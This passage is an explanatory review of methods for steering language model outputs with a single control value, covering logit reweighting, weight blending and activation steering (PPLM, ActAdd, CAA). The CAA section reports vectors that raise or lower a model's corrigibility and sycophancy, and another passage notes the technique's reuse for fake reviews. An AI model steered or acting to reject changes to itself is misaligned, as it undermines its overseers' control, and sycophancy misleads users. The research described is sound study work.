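# Steering language model outputs with a scalar control signal: methods, tests of controllability and failures

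## What a scalar control signal is, and the parts of a language model it acts on

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue, so it can also generate text. People usually influence its output with instructions in words. They can also use a scalar control signal, which is an adjustment to the model or its input whose strength is set by a single number, much as a dial sets the volume of a radio. At zero, the adjustment has no effect. Raising the number should make the text more cheerful, for example, or make it discuss sport more often, and negative numbers should have the opposite effect. The number is called the control value, written α (alpha), and the property of the text it is meant to raise or lower is called the target.

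Researchers build these dials partly for practical uses, such as reducing abusive text, and partly as experiments, because turning a dial attached to one part of a network shows whether that part affects the output. Researchers have to test whether the text changes in an orderly way as the dial turns. To understand how they can measure this, the reader needs to know how a model gets from text to probabilities.

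### From text to probabilities

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one German title in the book has 12 words and 27 tokens. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Any control that changes one token therefore also changes the context for every token after it.

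The model does not produce the probabilities directly. It first computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, a real number called a logit, and a function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(k) = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uₖ is the logit of token k and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

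Adding 1 to the logit of "all", with the other logits unchanged, raises its probability from 0.44 to 0.68. Adding another 1 raises it to 0.85, and a third raises it to 0.94, so each equal addition has a smaller effect on the probability. The effect is constant on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero when p is one half and has no upper or lower limit. For "all" it rises by exactly 1 each time, from −0.23 to 0.77, then 1.77, then 2.77. This happens because the odds of token k are exp(uₖ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits, so the log-odds equals uₖ minus a term that doesn't depend on uₖ. A control that acts evenly on the logits can therefore look erratic in a plot of probabilities.

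The same probabilities also measure how well a model predicts an existing text. Cross-entropy, which training on text reduces, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. In the textbook's running example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" then follows it with a probability of 0.77. The two-token continuation has a probability of 0.34 and a perplexity of about 1.7, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens at each step.

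Researchers throughout the steering literature use perplexity as a rough measure of fluency. They generate text with the control on, compute its perplexity with a second model, and treat a jump as a sign that something has gone wrong. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so values from models with different tokenisers are hard to compare. Low perplexity also doesn't prove that the text is good. Always picking the most likely token almost guarantees a low value, but Jurafsky and Martin describe the resulting text as generic and often quite repetitive.

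### Layers and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then revises these vectors. Its attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feedforward component, a small network, processes each position separately. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers.

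Jurafsky and Martin call this arrangement a residual stream, a view they credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream is the running vector at a token's position. Every component reads from it and adds its output to it, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components. Multiplying that final vector by the unembedding matrix gives the logits.

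Activations are the values that a network computes between input and output, including the residual stream. Because the stream is a running sum, an experimenter can add a vector to it as if the model had one more component, and the later layers will take the altered sum as input. In the textbook's formulation, the last step is a matrix multiplication, so a vector added just before it shifts every logit in proportion to the vector's size. A vector added at an earlier layer passes through nonlinear attention and feedforward components, so its effect on the logits is not guaranteed to be proportional to its size.

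### The four parts of a scalar control

Every scalar control needs a place where it enters the computation, a direction or rule that fixes what kind of change it makes there, a control value that fixes how much, and a readout that turns the resulting output into a number. If the place is the residual stream, the usual form is

x̃ = x + αv

where x is the activation that the model computed, v is a fixed direction known as a steering vector, and x̃ is what the next layer receives.

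Some controls apply a rule instead of a direction. A familiar example is temperature, which divides all the logits u by a number τ before the softmax. In the four-word example, a τ of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a τ of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a τ of 10 lowers it to 0.27, close to an even split. The neutral temperature is 1, but rewriting the division as u + αu, with α = 1/τ − 1, gives a dial of the standard kind. An α of zero changes nothing, positive values concentrate probability on the most likely token, and negative values, down towards −1, spread it out.

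The sign of α determines which way the push goes along the direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses a single direction both ways when the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) conflicts with the user's instruction. Positive values push the output towards the system prompt's instruction, and negative values push it towards the user's. In one case with a negative α, the model returned an elaborate nested data structure, while the unsteered response was a flat one with a single key.

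Which end counts as positive is a convention, since replacing v with −v swaps the two. Doubling v and halving α leaves αv unchanged, so an α of 5 in one study may not be comparable to an α of 5 in another.

Readouts differ in how much computation they need and in what they capture. The probability of a chosen token needs the least. Jurafsky and Martin get a sentiment score by giving the model a sentence and an unfinished statement of its sentiment, ending in "is:", and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Considering only those two tokens, the log-odds of "positive" is its logit minus the logit of "negative". This takes one run of the model and no random sampling, but the score measures how the model labels a sentence, which may not match the tone of what it would write.

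Other readouts score finished text. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) had models write up to 100 tokens, then used a separate classifier to estimate the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that the text was negative. Some studies ask another language model for a rating, or run a program that checks whether the text obeys a formal constraint. Text can score well on any of these readouts for the wrong reasons. At α = +5, one response in *How Language Models Choose Sides* passed the automatic check even though its meaning was distorted and it used an artificial future tense throughout.

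### The sentiment neuron

An early and very simple scalar control came out of work with a different aim. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict text also learns useful concepts. At OpenAI, they trained a network for about a month on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network was recurrent (a multiplicative LSTM) rather than a transformer. It had a single layer of 4,096 units, and it read and predicted one byte at a time, updating its internal state after each. It reached a cross-entropy of 1.12 bits per byte, or a per-byte perplexity of about 2.2, which is not comparable to the perplexity of a model that predicts whole tokens.

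Radford and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the network's internal state, with a penalty that favours using few units, and found that one unit stood out among those the classifiers relied on. After the network had read a film review from the IMDB collection, the value of this unit fell into one of two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% when all 4,096 units were used.

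Those figures show that the unit tracks sentiment, but a unit can track a property of the text without influencing the next prediction. To test whether this unit affects what the network generates, the researchers fixed it at +1 or −1 for every step of generation. At +1 the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced lines such as "A waste of time and money." The four parts here are the place (the network's internal state), the direction (one unit), the control value (the number at which the researchers held the unit) and the readout (a human reader's impression of the text).

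That readout is the weak point because the published evidence for the effect on generation is ten random samples, five for each setting, with no scores. The samples cover only two values of the control signal, so they cannot show how sentiment changes as the value rises. The negative samples are also mixed, and one praises a "Great little item" before it turns to a complaint. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Their result shows that a single number inside a language model can shift the sentiment of its output, but not how far or how reliably.

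The experiment also departs from the form x + αv because it replaced the unit's value instead of adding to it. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), which reused the technique to produce fake reviews of a chosen sentiment, also overwrites the unit's output, with +1 or −1. Holding the unit at 0 is still an intervention, because the unit would no longer record the sentiment the text had built up. The network is left unchanged only if the unit isn't fixed at all. Holding a unit at a value c amounts to adding c minus its current value, so the amount added differs from one step to the next, whereas an additive control adds the same amount at every step and the final value varies.

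A single unit is a special case of a direction, a vector with only one nonzero entry. Radford and colleagues call it an open question why one unit of this network came to represent sentiment, though they suspect that the way an LSTM updates its units individually may encourage it. Steering vectors for transformers generally have many nonzero entries.

### Steering and control

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering from control. Steering biases a model's representations or outputs towards a desired result without guaranteeing success. Control requires an explicit mechanism that enforces a constraint, with a formal guarantee that the representations or outputs end up inside a well-defined set, often one specified in numbers. For example, a scalar signal that usually makes a review more positive is enough for steering, but only control in this strict sense would ensure that the probability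 of positive sentiment stays above 0.75.

By that standard, the sentiment neuron counts as steering, and so does adding αv with a fixed α. Cheng and Amo Alonso object that a fixed push ignores whether the text already meets the goal, and can therefore be too strong for one prompt and too weak for another. Their own method computes the size of the push from the current activation. It guarantees only that the activations land in a region that a linear classifier, trained on labelled examples, marks as allowed. Extending that guarantee to the generated text requires further, rather strict assumptions, so even this method has to rely on experiments to show control of the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe the control of model behaviour itself as an open problem. The term "control value" refers only to the setting of the control signal and implies nothing about the result.

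### Where the control can enter

Cheng and Amo Alonso also provide a way to sort methods by where they act on the model. They describe a model as a chain of functions, one per layer, that turns a text into a probability distribution over the next token. A control can alter the input, the output scores, or the internal activations that pass from one function to the next. A fourth option is to change the model's weights, the trained numbers inside the functions, which is the only option that changes the functions themselves. In practice, the choice often depends on access to the model. Anyone can change a model's input, but changing its activations normally requires a copy of the weights, which the developers of closed models do not release.

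## Setting the control at the model's input, weights or output scores

Controls at the model's input date back at least to 2019, when they worked more like switches than dials. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, cut 140 GB of text into sequences and put a control code at the start of each one. The code was a token that named the kind of text, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. They then trained a transformer with 1.63 billion parameters in the ordinary way, to predict each next token. Because the code c always came first, the model learned

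p(x | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

instead of the plain p(x), where x is a whole text and xᵢ is its i-th token. To use the control, a person types a code in front of the prompt. After the opening words "A knife", the Horror code led to a scream and a weeping spider, while the Reviews code led to "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well."

### Numbers in the input

A control code can also include a number, such as the star rating that a CTRL user can put after the Reviews code to request a matching review. But the model receives the rating as ordinary tokens, and the training objective doesn't require the text for a rating of 3 to fall between the text for 2 and the text for 4. The model has to learn that order from the examples, and a rating that never occurred in training has no reliable meaning.

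Nvidia's SteerLM (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to chat models, with several numeric labels at once. The developers first train a scoring model on responses that people have rated for attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity, then use it to label a larger collection of responses. They fine-tune the language model, or train it further, on the labelled responses, with each response's scores written beside its prompt. A user can then write a high number for humour and a low one for toxicity, and the model receives these numbers as tokens in its input.

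Samuel, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *CIE*, replaced the written number with a point on a line. Their method adds two trainable vectors to the model, e_low and e_high, which represent the smallest and largest amounts of a property. For a requested amount c between the limits c_low and c_high, a program computes

α = (c − c_low) / (c_high − c_low)

e_c = (1 − α)·e_low + α·e_high

and appends e_c to the user's instruction as if it were the embedding of one more token. With limits of 1 and 200 words, a request for 50 words gives an α of about 0.25. (Samuel and colleagues define α the other way round, with 1 at the low end.) An α of zero here requests the minimum amount, and no setting restores the original model.

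During training, the program counts the words in each reference answer and computes e_c from that count. It then updates the whole model and the two vectors to make that answer more likely after that signal. At run time, the control adds one input position.

Samuel and colleagues tested the method on response length, which a program can count exactly. They gave three open chat models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 instructions at ten target lengths from 20 to 200 words. They compared the results with those of the unmodified models, prompted to write an exact number of words. The method raised the share of responses within 10% of the requested length from 39% to 72% for Llama 3, from 10% to 68% for Gemma and from 15% to 63% for Qwen1.5. It was well calibrated on average, meaning that average lengths almost exactly matched the requested lengths, but only 4% to 5% of responses had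 exactly the requested number of words.

Some of that gain may come from the fine-tuning on length itself, whatever the form of the signal. Samuel and colleagues also compared their method with Ruler, an earlier method that gives the model a discrete length token. This comparison is more informative because they trained both methods on the same data. With an error of up to ten words allowed, their method succeeded in 66% of cases on Llama 3 and Ruler in 49%. The gaps were smaller on Gemma (72% against 62%) and Qwen1.5 (46% against 40%).

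Samuel and colleagues attribute the advantage to the line, which gives similar lengths similar vectors, so the model should need fewer examples of each length. Their test with less data only partly fits this explanation. With a quarter of the training data, the two methods' results on Llama 3 were almost the same, at 13% and 12%, and the large gap appeared only with the full set.

The fine-tuning did little visible harm to quality. GPT-4 compared the answers with those from the best of three length prompts and preferred each set about equally often, with many ties. It is unclear whether the method would work as well for sentiment. Samuel and colleagues point out that properties such as politeness and sarcasm lack an obvious continuous scale, which the training data would need.

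### Blending the weights of two models

Instead of training one model to respond to a number, a developer can train two models at opposite extremes and blend them. If θ₋ stands for all the weights of a model fine-tuned on negative text, and θ₊ for those of a copy fine-tuned on positive text, the blended model has the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₋ + αθ₊ = θ₋ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

An α of 0 gives the negative model and an α of 1 gives the positive one. The program combines the two models once for each value of α, and the result runs as fast as a single model.

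Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, tested this on Llama 2 7B with sentiment, politeness, formality, simplicity and humour. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction for each layer, so they only had to blend the corrections. At each setting, the models wrote three continuations of each of 1,000 story prompts, and a separate classifier scored them for the property. Every score rose smoothly as the setting went from 0 to 1. The rise was close to a straight line for politeness, formality and simplicity, while sentiment and humour levelled off at one or both ends.

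The formula also allows values of α outside the range from 0 to 1. An α of 1.5, for example, goes past the positive model by half the distance between the two models. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that many of the scores kept moving in the expected direction down to an α of about −1 and up to about 2. Beyond those points, the scores became unpredictable and perplexity on ordinary text rose steeply. They suggest that poor text quality caused the erratic scores. No training data corresponds to values of α outside 0 to 1, so the method assumes that moving further in the same direction through the weights continues to have the same effect.

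*Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared weight blending with other ways of mixing the same two styles. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on responses in opposite styles and varied α from −0.5 to 1.5. With weight blending, the output's style closely followed a straight line as α changed, with an average error of 0.73 on the paper's scale. Averaging the two models' hidden activations at every layer did about as well, with an error of 0.67, but required running both models.

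They also tried fine-tuning a fresh model on a mixture of the two training sets for each value of α. This had a larger average error of 1.28, but it was the most accurate method on sentiment, with an error of 0.25 against 1.49 for weight blending. However, it needs a new training run for every setting, and it cannot go beyond the endpoints because neither set can make up more than 100% of the mixture.

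The difference θ₊ − θ₋ can also be added to a third model that had no style training. The control value then has its usual meaning, in which an α of zero leaves the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues added their differences to Qwen's standard chat model. Per unit of α, the sentiment readout moved about 35% as far as in the original experiment, while response length moved 123% as far. On school mathematics problems, the same length difference had 38% of its original effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that a chat model starts from a more neutral style, which leaves less room for change, and that a style takes a different form in each task. A value of α tuned on one model or task therefore needs checking before it is reused on another.

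### Reweighting the output scores

Other methods leave the weights frozen and correct the model's output at every step. Most of them rest on Bayes' rule. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x, and p(target | x) the probability that x has the target property. Then

p(x | target) = p(x) · p(target | x) / p(target)

The denominator is the same for every text, so the probability of a text x given the target is proportional to p(x) · p(target | x). *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) describes this split as practical because the language model can be trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and each new control needs only a classifier trained on a smaller amount of labelled text.

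Bayes' rule has no dial in it. To create one, developers raise the classifier's term to a power:

p(x) · p(target | x)^α

*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) calls this exponent an ad hoc addition. When α is 0, the classifier has no influence. When α is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and larger values give the classifier more weight than the rule justifies.

A language model writes one token at a time, so a program has to apply the formula to each candidate token k. Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication and gives a new logit:

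u′ₖ = uₖ + α · ln p(target | text so far, k)

Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if the next token is "lovely" and 0.3 if it is "dull". The ratio of the probability of "lovely" to that of "dull" then grows threefold at an α of 1 and ninefold at an α of 2. With a perfect classifier and an α of 1, this procedure produces the exact distribution given by Bayes' rule. At other values of α, it only approximates the formula for whole texts, because the softmax rescales the probabilities at every step by an amount that depends on the text so far.

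Negative values of α need care in this form. At an α of −1, the program divides by p(target | x), so a text with a probability of 0.001 gets ten times the weight it would get at 0.01, although in both cases it almost certainly lacks the target. To favour text without the target, the program would instead multiply by 1 − p(target | x), which is nearly the same in both cases (0.999 and 0.99).

To estimate the classifier's term for an unfinished text, FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier on the openings of labelled texts, each with the label of the complete text. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether the finished text will have the property. At each step, the program appends each candidate token to the text so far and runs the classifier on the result. Vocabularies are large, so in practice it does this only for the most likely candidates.

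GeDi (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) avoids running a classifier on every candidate by using a second, smaller language model trained with control codes, as CTRL is. The program runs this model twice, once with the code for the target and once with the code for its opposite. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token k. The program then compares how likely the text is under the two codes and uses Bayes' rule to calculate p(target | text so far, k) for the whole vocabulary.

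DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses two small models, an "expert" fine-tuned on text with the target and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on text with the opposite property. It adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

u′ₖ = uₖ + α(u⁺ₖ − u⁻ₖ)

In the four-word example from the previous section, "all" had a probability of 0.44. If the expert's logit for "all" is 0.5 higher than the anti-expert's, and the two models' logits match for every other word, an α of 2 adds 1 to the logit for "all" and raises its probability to 0.68.

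The formula is still based on Bayes' rule, but it uses odds instead of a probability. If the two small models are accurate, the ratio of their probabilities for a token is proportional to the odds that the text will have the target attribute once that token is added. The odds form also treats both signs of α alike, since a negative α swaps the roles of expert and anti-expert.

Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that Sanchez and colleagues (2023) applied to text in *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, needs no extra model. The program runs the same language model with and without an instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone, and computes

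u′ₖ = uₖ + α(uₖ with the instruction − uₖ without it)

where uₖ is the logit without the instruction. By Bayes' rule, the bracket measures how strongly token k suggests that the instruction was present. An α of 0 ignores the instruction, an α of 1 is the same as ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate whatever difference the instruction makes. The control can therefore only amplify an effect that the prompt already has.

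All of these formulas add logarithms or logits. Averaging the probabilities themselves works less well when α is below 0 or above 1, because it can produce negative values. If the negative model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the positive model gives it 0.1, an α of 1.5 yields −0.5 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.1 = −0.05. Wang and colleagues averaged probabilities this way, setting negative values to zero before rescaling. This method had the largest average error of those they compared (2.20) and extrapolated poorly. They conclude that combining models only at the final output is not enough, but they blended probabilities and not logits, so the result is not evidence against DExperts.

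### LM-Steer

LM-Steer, from Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, also acts on the output scores, but it gets the correction from the main model's own vectors. Each token in the vocabulary has an output embedding e, a column of the unembedding matrix. The logit of a token is the dot product of its embedding with c, the final vector that the model computes from the text so far. LM-Steer replaces every output embedding e with

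e′ = e + αWe

where W is a square matrix that training has to find. The logit then becomes

c·e′ = c·e + α(c·We)

In a given context, each token's logit changes in proportion to α. The slope, c·We, depends on both the token and the context, so the same word can gain probability in one sentence and lose it in another. A simpler control, which Han and colleagues call a soft word blacklist, adds an amount to each token's logit that doesn't depend on the context.

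Training freezes the language model and adjusts only the new matrix, W. It uses texts labelled positive or negative and a small default value, α₀ = 0.001, which is arbitrary because a larger W can make up for a smaller α. Training changes W to make positive texts more likely at +α₀ and negative texts more likely at −α₀. One matrix serves both signs because it has to encode a difference that favours positive texts when added and negative texts when subtracted.

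The two groups also differ from the model's original training data in some of the same ways. Film reviews, for example, are all about films, whether positive or negative. A single matrix that is added for one group and subtracted for the other cannot represent a shift common to both, so Han and colleagues train a second matrix to capture that shift and add it for both groups.

For GPT-2 Large, whose vectors have 1,280 numbers, W has about 1.6 million entries, or 0.2% of the model's size. The second matrix roughly doubles the number of values to train. Training took 1,000 steps on a single graphics processor.

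In practice, the software multiplies c by the matrix and adds α times the result to c, which gives the same logits as editing the embeddings but takes less work. In this form, LM-Steer looks much like adding a steering vector at the last layer, except that the vector changes with the context.

Han and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about how text is generated, changing the style of text is equivalent to linearly transforming the output embeddings. They further prove that a suitable LM-Steer can represent any two distributions over texts of limited length, one at each sign of the control value. The second proof relies on freely chosen embeddings and a separate dimension for every possible sequence, so it is little evidence of what a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix can do in an existing model.

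The main results, on detoxification and sentiment, come from the 2019 GPT-2 models, though Han and colleagues also ran the detoxification test on newer models such as Llama 2 7B. For detoxification, the models continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored the results from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues averaged the highest toxicity score for each prompt. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.527, and GPT-2 Large with LM-Steer at α = 0.005 scored 0.249. The probability of a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 0.520 to 0.089. On the same two measures, the largest version of DExperts scored 0.314 and 0.128, and GeDi scored 0.363 and 0.217. Perplexity was 28 with LM-Steer, 32 with DExperts and 60 with GeDi.

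LM-Steer had a smaller advantage in human judgements. Four student annotators compared 50 outputs from LM-Steer with outputs from DExperts. They rated LM-Steer's output less toxic in 24% of comparisons and DExperts' in 19.5%, with ties in the rest.

The soft word blacklist also did well on this task, with an average worst score of 0.270 and a perplexity of 18. Much of detoxification may consist of avoiding certain words, which needs little sensitivity to context.

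Context mattered more for sentiment. Han and colleagues used positive, neutral and negative prompts, on which unsteered GPT-2 wrote positive continuations about 99%, 50% and 0% of the time. With LM-Steer on GPT-2 Large at α = +0.005, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 91% on neutral prompts and from 0% to 41% on negative prompts. At α = −0.005, it fell from 50% to 8% on neutral prompts and from 99% to 55% on positive prompts. The two signs had effects of similar size, as expected from the training method. With the blacklist, only 26% of continuations of negative prompts were positive, and perplexity was 99, compared with 41 for LM-Steer.

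DExperts steered positive prompts towards negative text more effectively than LM-Steer, leaving 36% of continuations positive compared with LM-Steer's 55%. LM-Steer's text was also more repetitive. At the positive setting, its share of distinct words was 0.46, compared with 0.56 for DExperts and 0.58 for unsteered text.

To test intermediate values, Han and colleagues ran a sweep, using the same prompts at a series of α values from −0.005 to 0.005, and plotted the distribution of sentiment scores at each setting. The whole distribution shifted as α changed, but they published only the plot, without the numbers behind it, so the result is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its calibration.

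They did publish figures for a detoxification sweep on a separate set of prompts. As α rose from 0.001 to 0.008, the average worst toxicity score fell at every step, from 0.542 to 0.306, while perplexity rose from 24.2 to 31.3. They chose 0.005 for their main experiments as a compromise. At that setting, the toxicity score was 0.370 in the sweep but 0.249 in the main results, so the sweep's trend is more useful than its exact levels.

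In one of their examples, GPT-2 Large continued the word "What" with an insult at α = −0.005. With no steering (α = 0), it wrote harmless text about car engines. At 0.003 it asked "What's on your mind?" twice, and at 0.005 it wrote about Netflix. Raising α changed the subject even though the unsteered text had no toxicity to remove.

Han and colleagues found that 30 training examples were enough to reach a toxicity score of 0.322, although fluency required about 3,000. They acknowledge that the method suits targets that depend on wording and is less able to control sentence structure or logical argument.

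### Cost, training and access

The methods require different amounts of computation before and during generation. Han and colleagues found that decoding with LM-Steer took 1.24 times as long as with the unmodified model, compared with 1.98 times for DExperts and 2.94 times for GeDi. PPLM, which adjusts hidden activations with a classifier's gradients at each step, took 270 times as long.

| Method | What α sets or multiplies | Training before use | Work per token | Access needed |
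|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | A number written in the prompt | A scoring model, then fine-tuning | One run of the model | Weights for training, then only the prompt |
| CIE | A position between two input vectors | Fine-tuning of the whole model | One run | Weights and input embeddings |
| Weight blending | The mix of two sets of weights | Two fine-tuned models | One run, after one merge per value of α | Weights |
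| FUDGE | A classifier's log-probability | A classifier for unfinished text | One run, plus the classifier on each candidate | Output scores |
| GeDi | A log-probability from a small language model | One small model with control codes | One run, plus two small ones | Output scores and a shared vocabulary |
| DExperts | The difference between two small models' logits | Two small models | One run, plus two small ones | Output scores and a shared vocabulary |
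| Classifier-free guidance | The difference an instruction makes to the logits | None | Two runs | Output scores |
| LM-Steer | The term c·We | One matrix, or two with the shared shift | One run, plus a matrix multiplication | Final vector or output embeddings |

The measured ratios come from small models and would change with model size. The two helper models in DExperts add little computation when the main model is a hundred times larger than they are, but classifier-free guidance always doubles the number of runs.

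Methods that act on the output scores can also change α between tokens or use a different value for each user of the same running model. Weight blending can't easily do this, because one merged set of weights serves every request until the program merges another.

The choice of control also depends on the user's access to the model. A service that returns only text allows none of these controls unless its developer trained the model to respond to a number in the prompt. If it also returns scores for the most likely tokens, the user can approximate FUDGE or classifier-free guidance, but only among those tokens.

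## Adding the control to internal activations: activation steering and representation engineering

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, most simply by adding a steering vector at one layer:

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at one token position.

Adding v to the activations is trivial, so most of the research is about how to find v. Some methods search for it with gradients, some subtract the activations for one text from those for another, and some take it from a separate model trained on the activations.

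### Vectors from gradients

An early method, PPLM, has no fixed v at all. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, combined GPT-2 with a small classifier that estimates how likely the text is to have the target property. Before each new token, the program computes a gradient, g, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise the classifier's log-probability fastest. It then takes a step in that direction:

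ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, γ is a fixed setting, and ΔH is the accumulated change. The program applies the change to the stored keys and values, the vectors attention uses to draw on earlier tokens. It repeats the step 3 to 10 times per token. If γ is 1, every step has length α, regardless of the gradient's length.

Unconstrained, this procedure finds activations that score well on the classifier but produce unnatural text. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalized departures from the unmodified model's predictions, and mixed the modified and unmodified probabilities before choosing each token.

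The simplest classifier was a list of topic words, scored by the total probability GPT-2 gave to those words. Human annotators judged 11.1% of ordinary GPT-2 passages to be on topic, compared with 46.9% of passages generated with the gradient steps. Related words that were not on the list also became more likely. Average fluency fell only from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

Sentiment was harder to control. Steering with a trained classifier raised the share of passages with the requested sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%, but lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79. Also generating several passages and keeping the one the classifier scored highest raised the share to 73.7%. The same selection raised unsteered GPT-2's share to 41.5%, so PPLM's best sentiment result depends heavily on selection as well as steering.

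PPLM computes gradients several times for every token, which accounts for the 270-fold slowdown that Han and colleagues measured. Computing a vector once and reusing it avoids this slowdown.

*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), by Subramani, Suresh and Peters, moved the optimisation to before generation. The researchers froze a small GPT-2 model and searched for a vector z that would make it produce one chosen sentence x:

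ẑ = argmax over z of Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a retrospective on this line of work, reports how well the model reproduced the sentences, scored by word overlap out of 100. Vectors added in a middle layer scored above 99, even when they were added only at the first token position. Vectors added to the token embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the logits scored 7. The last result makes sense because a fixed vector at that point adds the same amounts to the logits at every step, so it cannot specify word order.

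Reproducing a sentence shows how much information a vector can carry, but not that the vector represents anything general. In earlier experiments on LSTMs, Subramani found vectors that reproduced random sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. The 2022 study computed a sentiment direction by subtracting the average vector for negative Yelp reviews from the average for positive ones. In one published example, adding this direction left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged at α values of 0.5 and 1.0, and changed "bland" to "tasty" at 1.5. In the other, subtracting it turned "the taste is excellent!" into a repetitive sentence about bitterness.

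The term "steering vector" comes from this work, where it meant a vector that makes a model generate one exact sentence. It now usually means a vector for a concept or behaviour.

### Differences between contrasting texts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did away with the optimisation. Their method, Activation Addition (ActAdd), needs only two short prompts. The program runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracts:

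v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

It then adds αv to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. If the contrasting prompts have several tokens, the subtraction gives a separate vector for each position. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The subtraction removes what the two prompts share, such as being a single word at the start of a text. This seems to matter, because steering with a vector made from "Love" and a blank prompt, with an α of 3, left the model as insulting as before.

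ActAdd and inserting a word into the prompt have different effects, at least for the topic of weddings, which Turner and colleagues tested. They measured perplexity on existing sentences under each intervention and divided it by the unmodified model's perplexity, so a ratio below 1 means better prediction. On sentences about weddings, the ActAdd vector gave a ratio of 0.875, and putting the word "weddings" in front of the text gave 0.890. On unrelated sentences, the vector had almost no effect (0.994), while the extra word made predictions clearly worse (1.132).

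The same vector also changed what the model wrote. After the words "I went up to my friend and said", about 2% of unsteered continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with more than 90% when the researchers added the vector at the best layer.

A single pair of prompts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the target. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Their method, known as CAA, uses

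v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(qᵢ, positive answer) − h(qᵢ, negative answer)]

where qᵢ is a multiple-choice question and N is the number of pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the final answer letter, A or B. The program records the activation at that letter. If the answer that shows the behaviour is A about as often as it is B, the difference between the letters themselves cancels out in the average.

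Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, including corrigibility, which in their questions means accepting changes to the model. On 50 new questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = +1 and 0.45 at α = −1. By contrast, steering in either direction lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, the one that tells users what they want to hear, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 at α = +1 and 0.56 at α = −1.

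The sycophancy vector did work in a published example of free text from the 7-billion-parameter model, in which a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. At α = +2 the model called this "a great idea", and at α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet.

### Probes, principal components and sparse features

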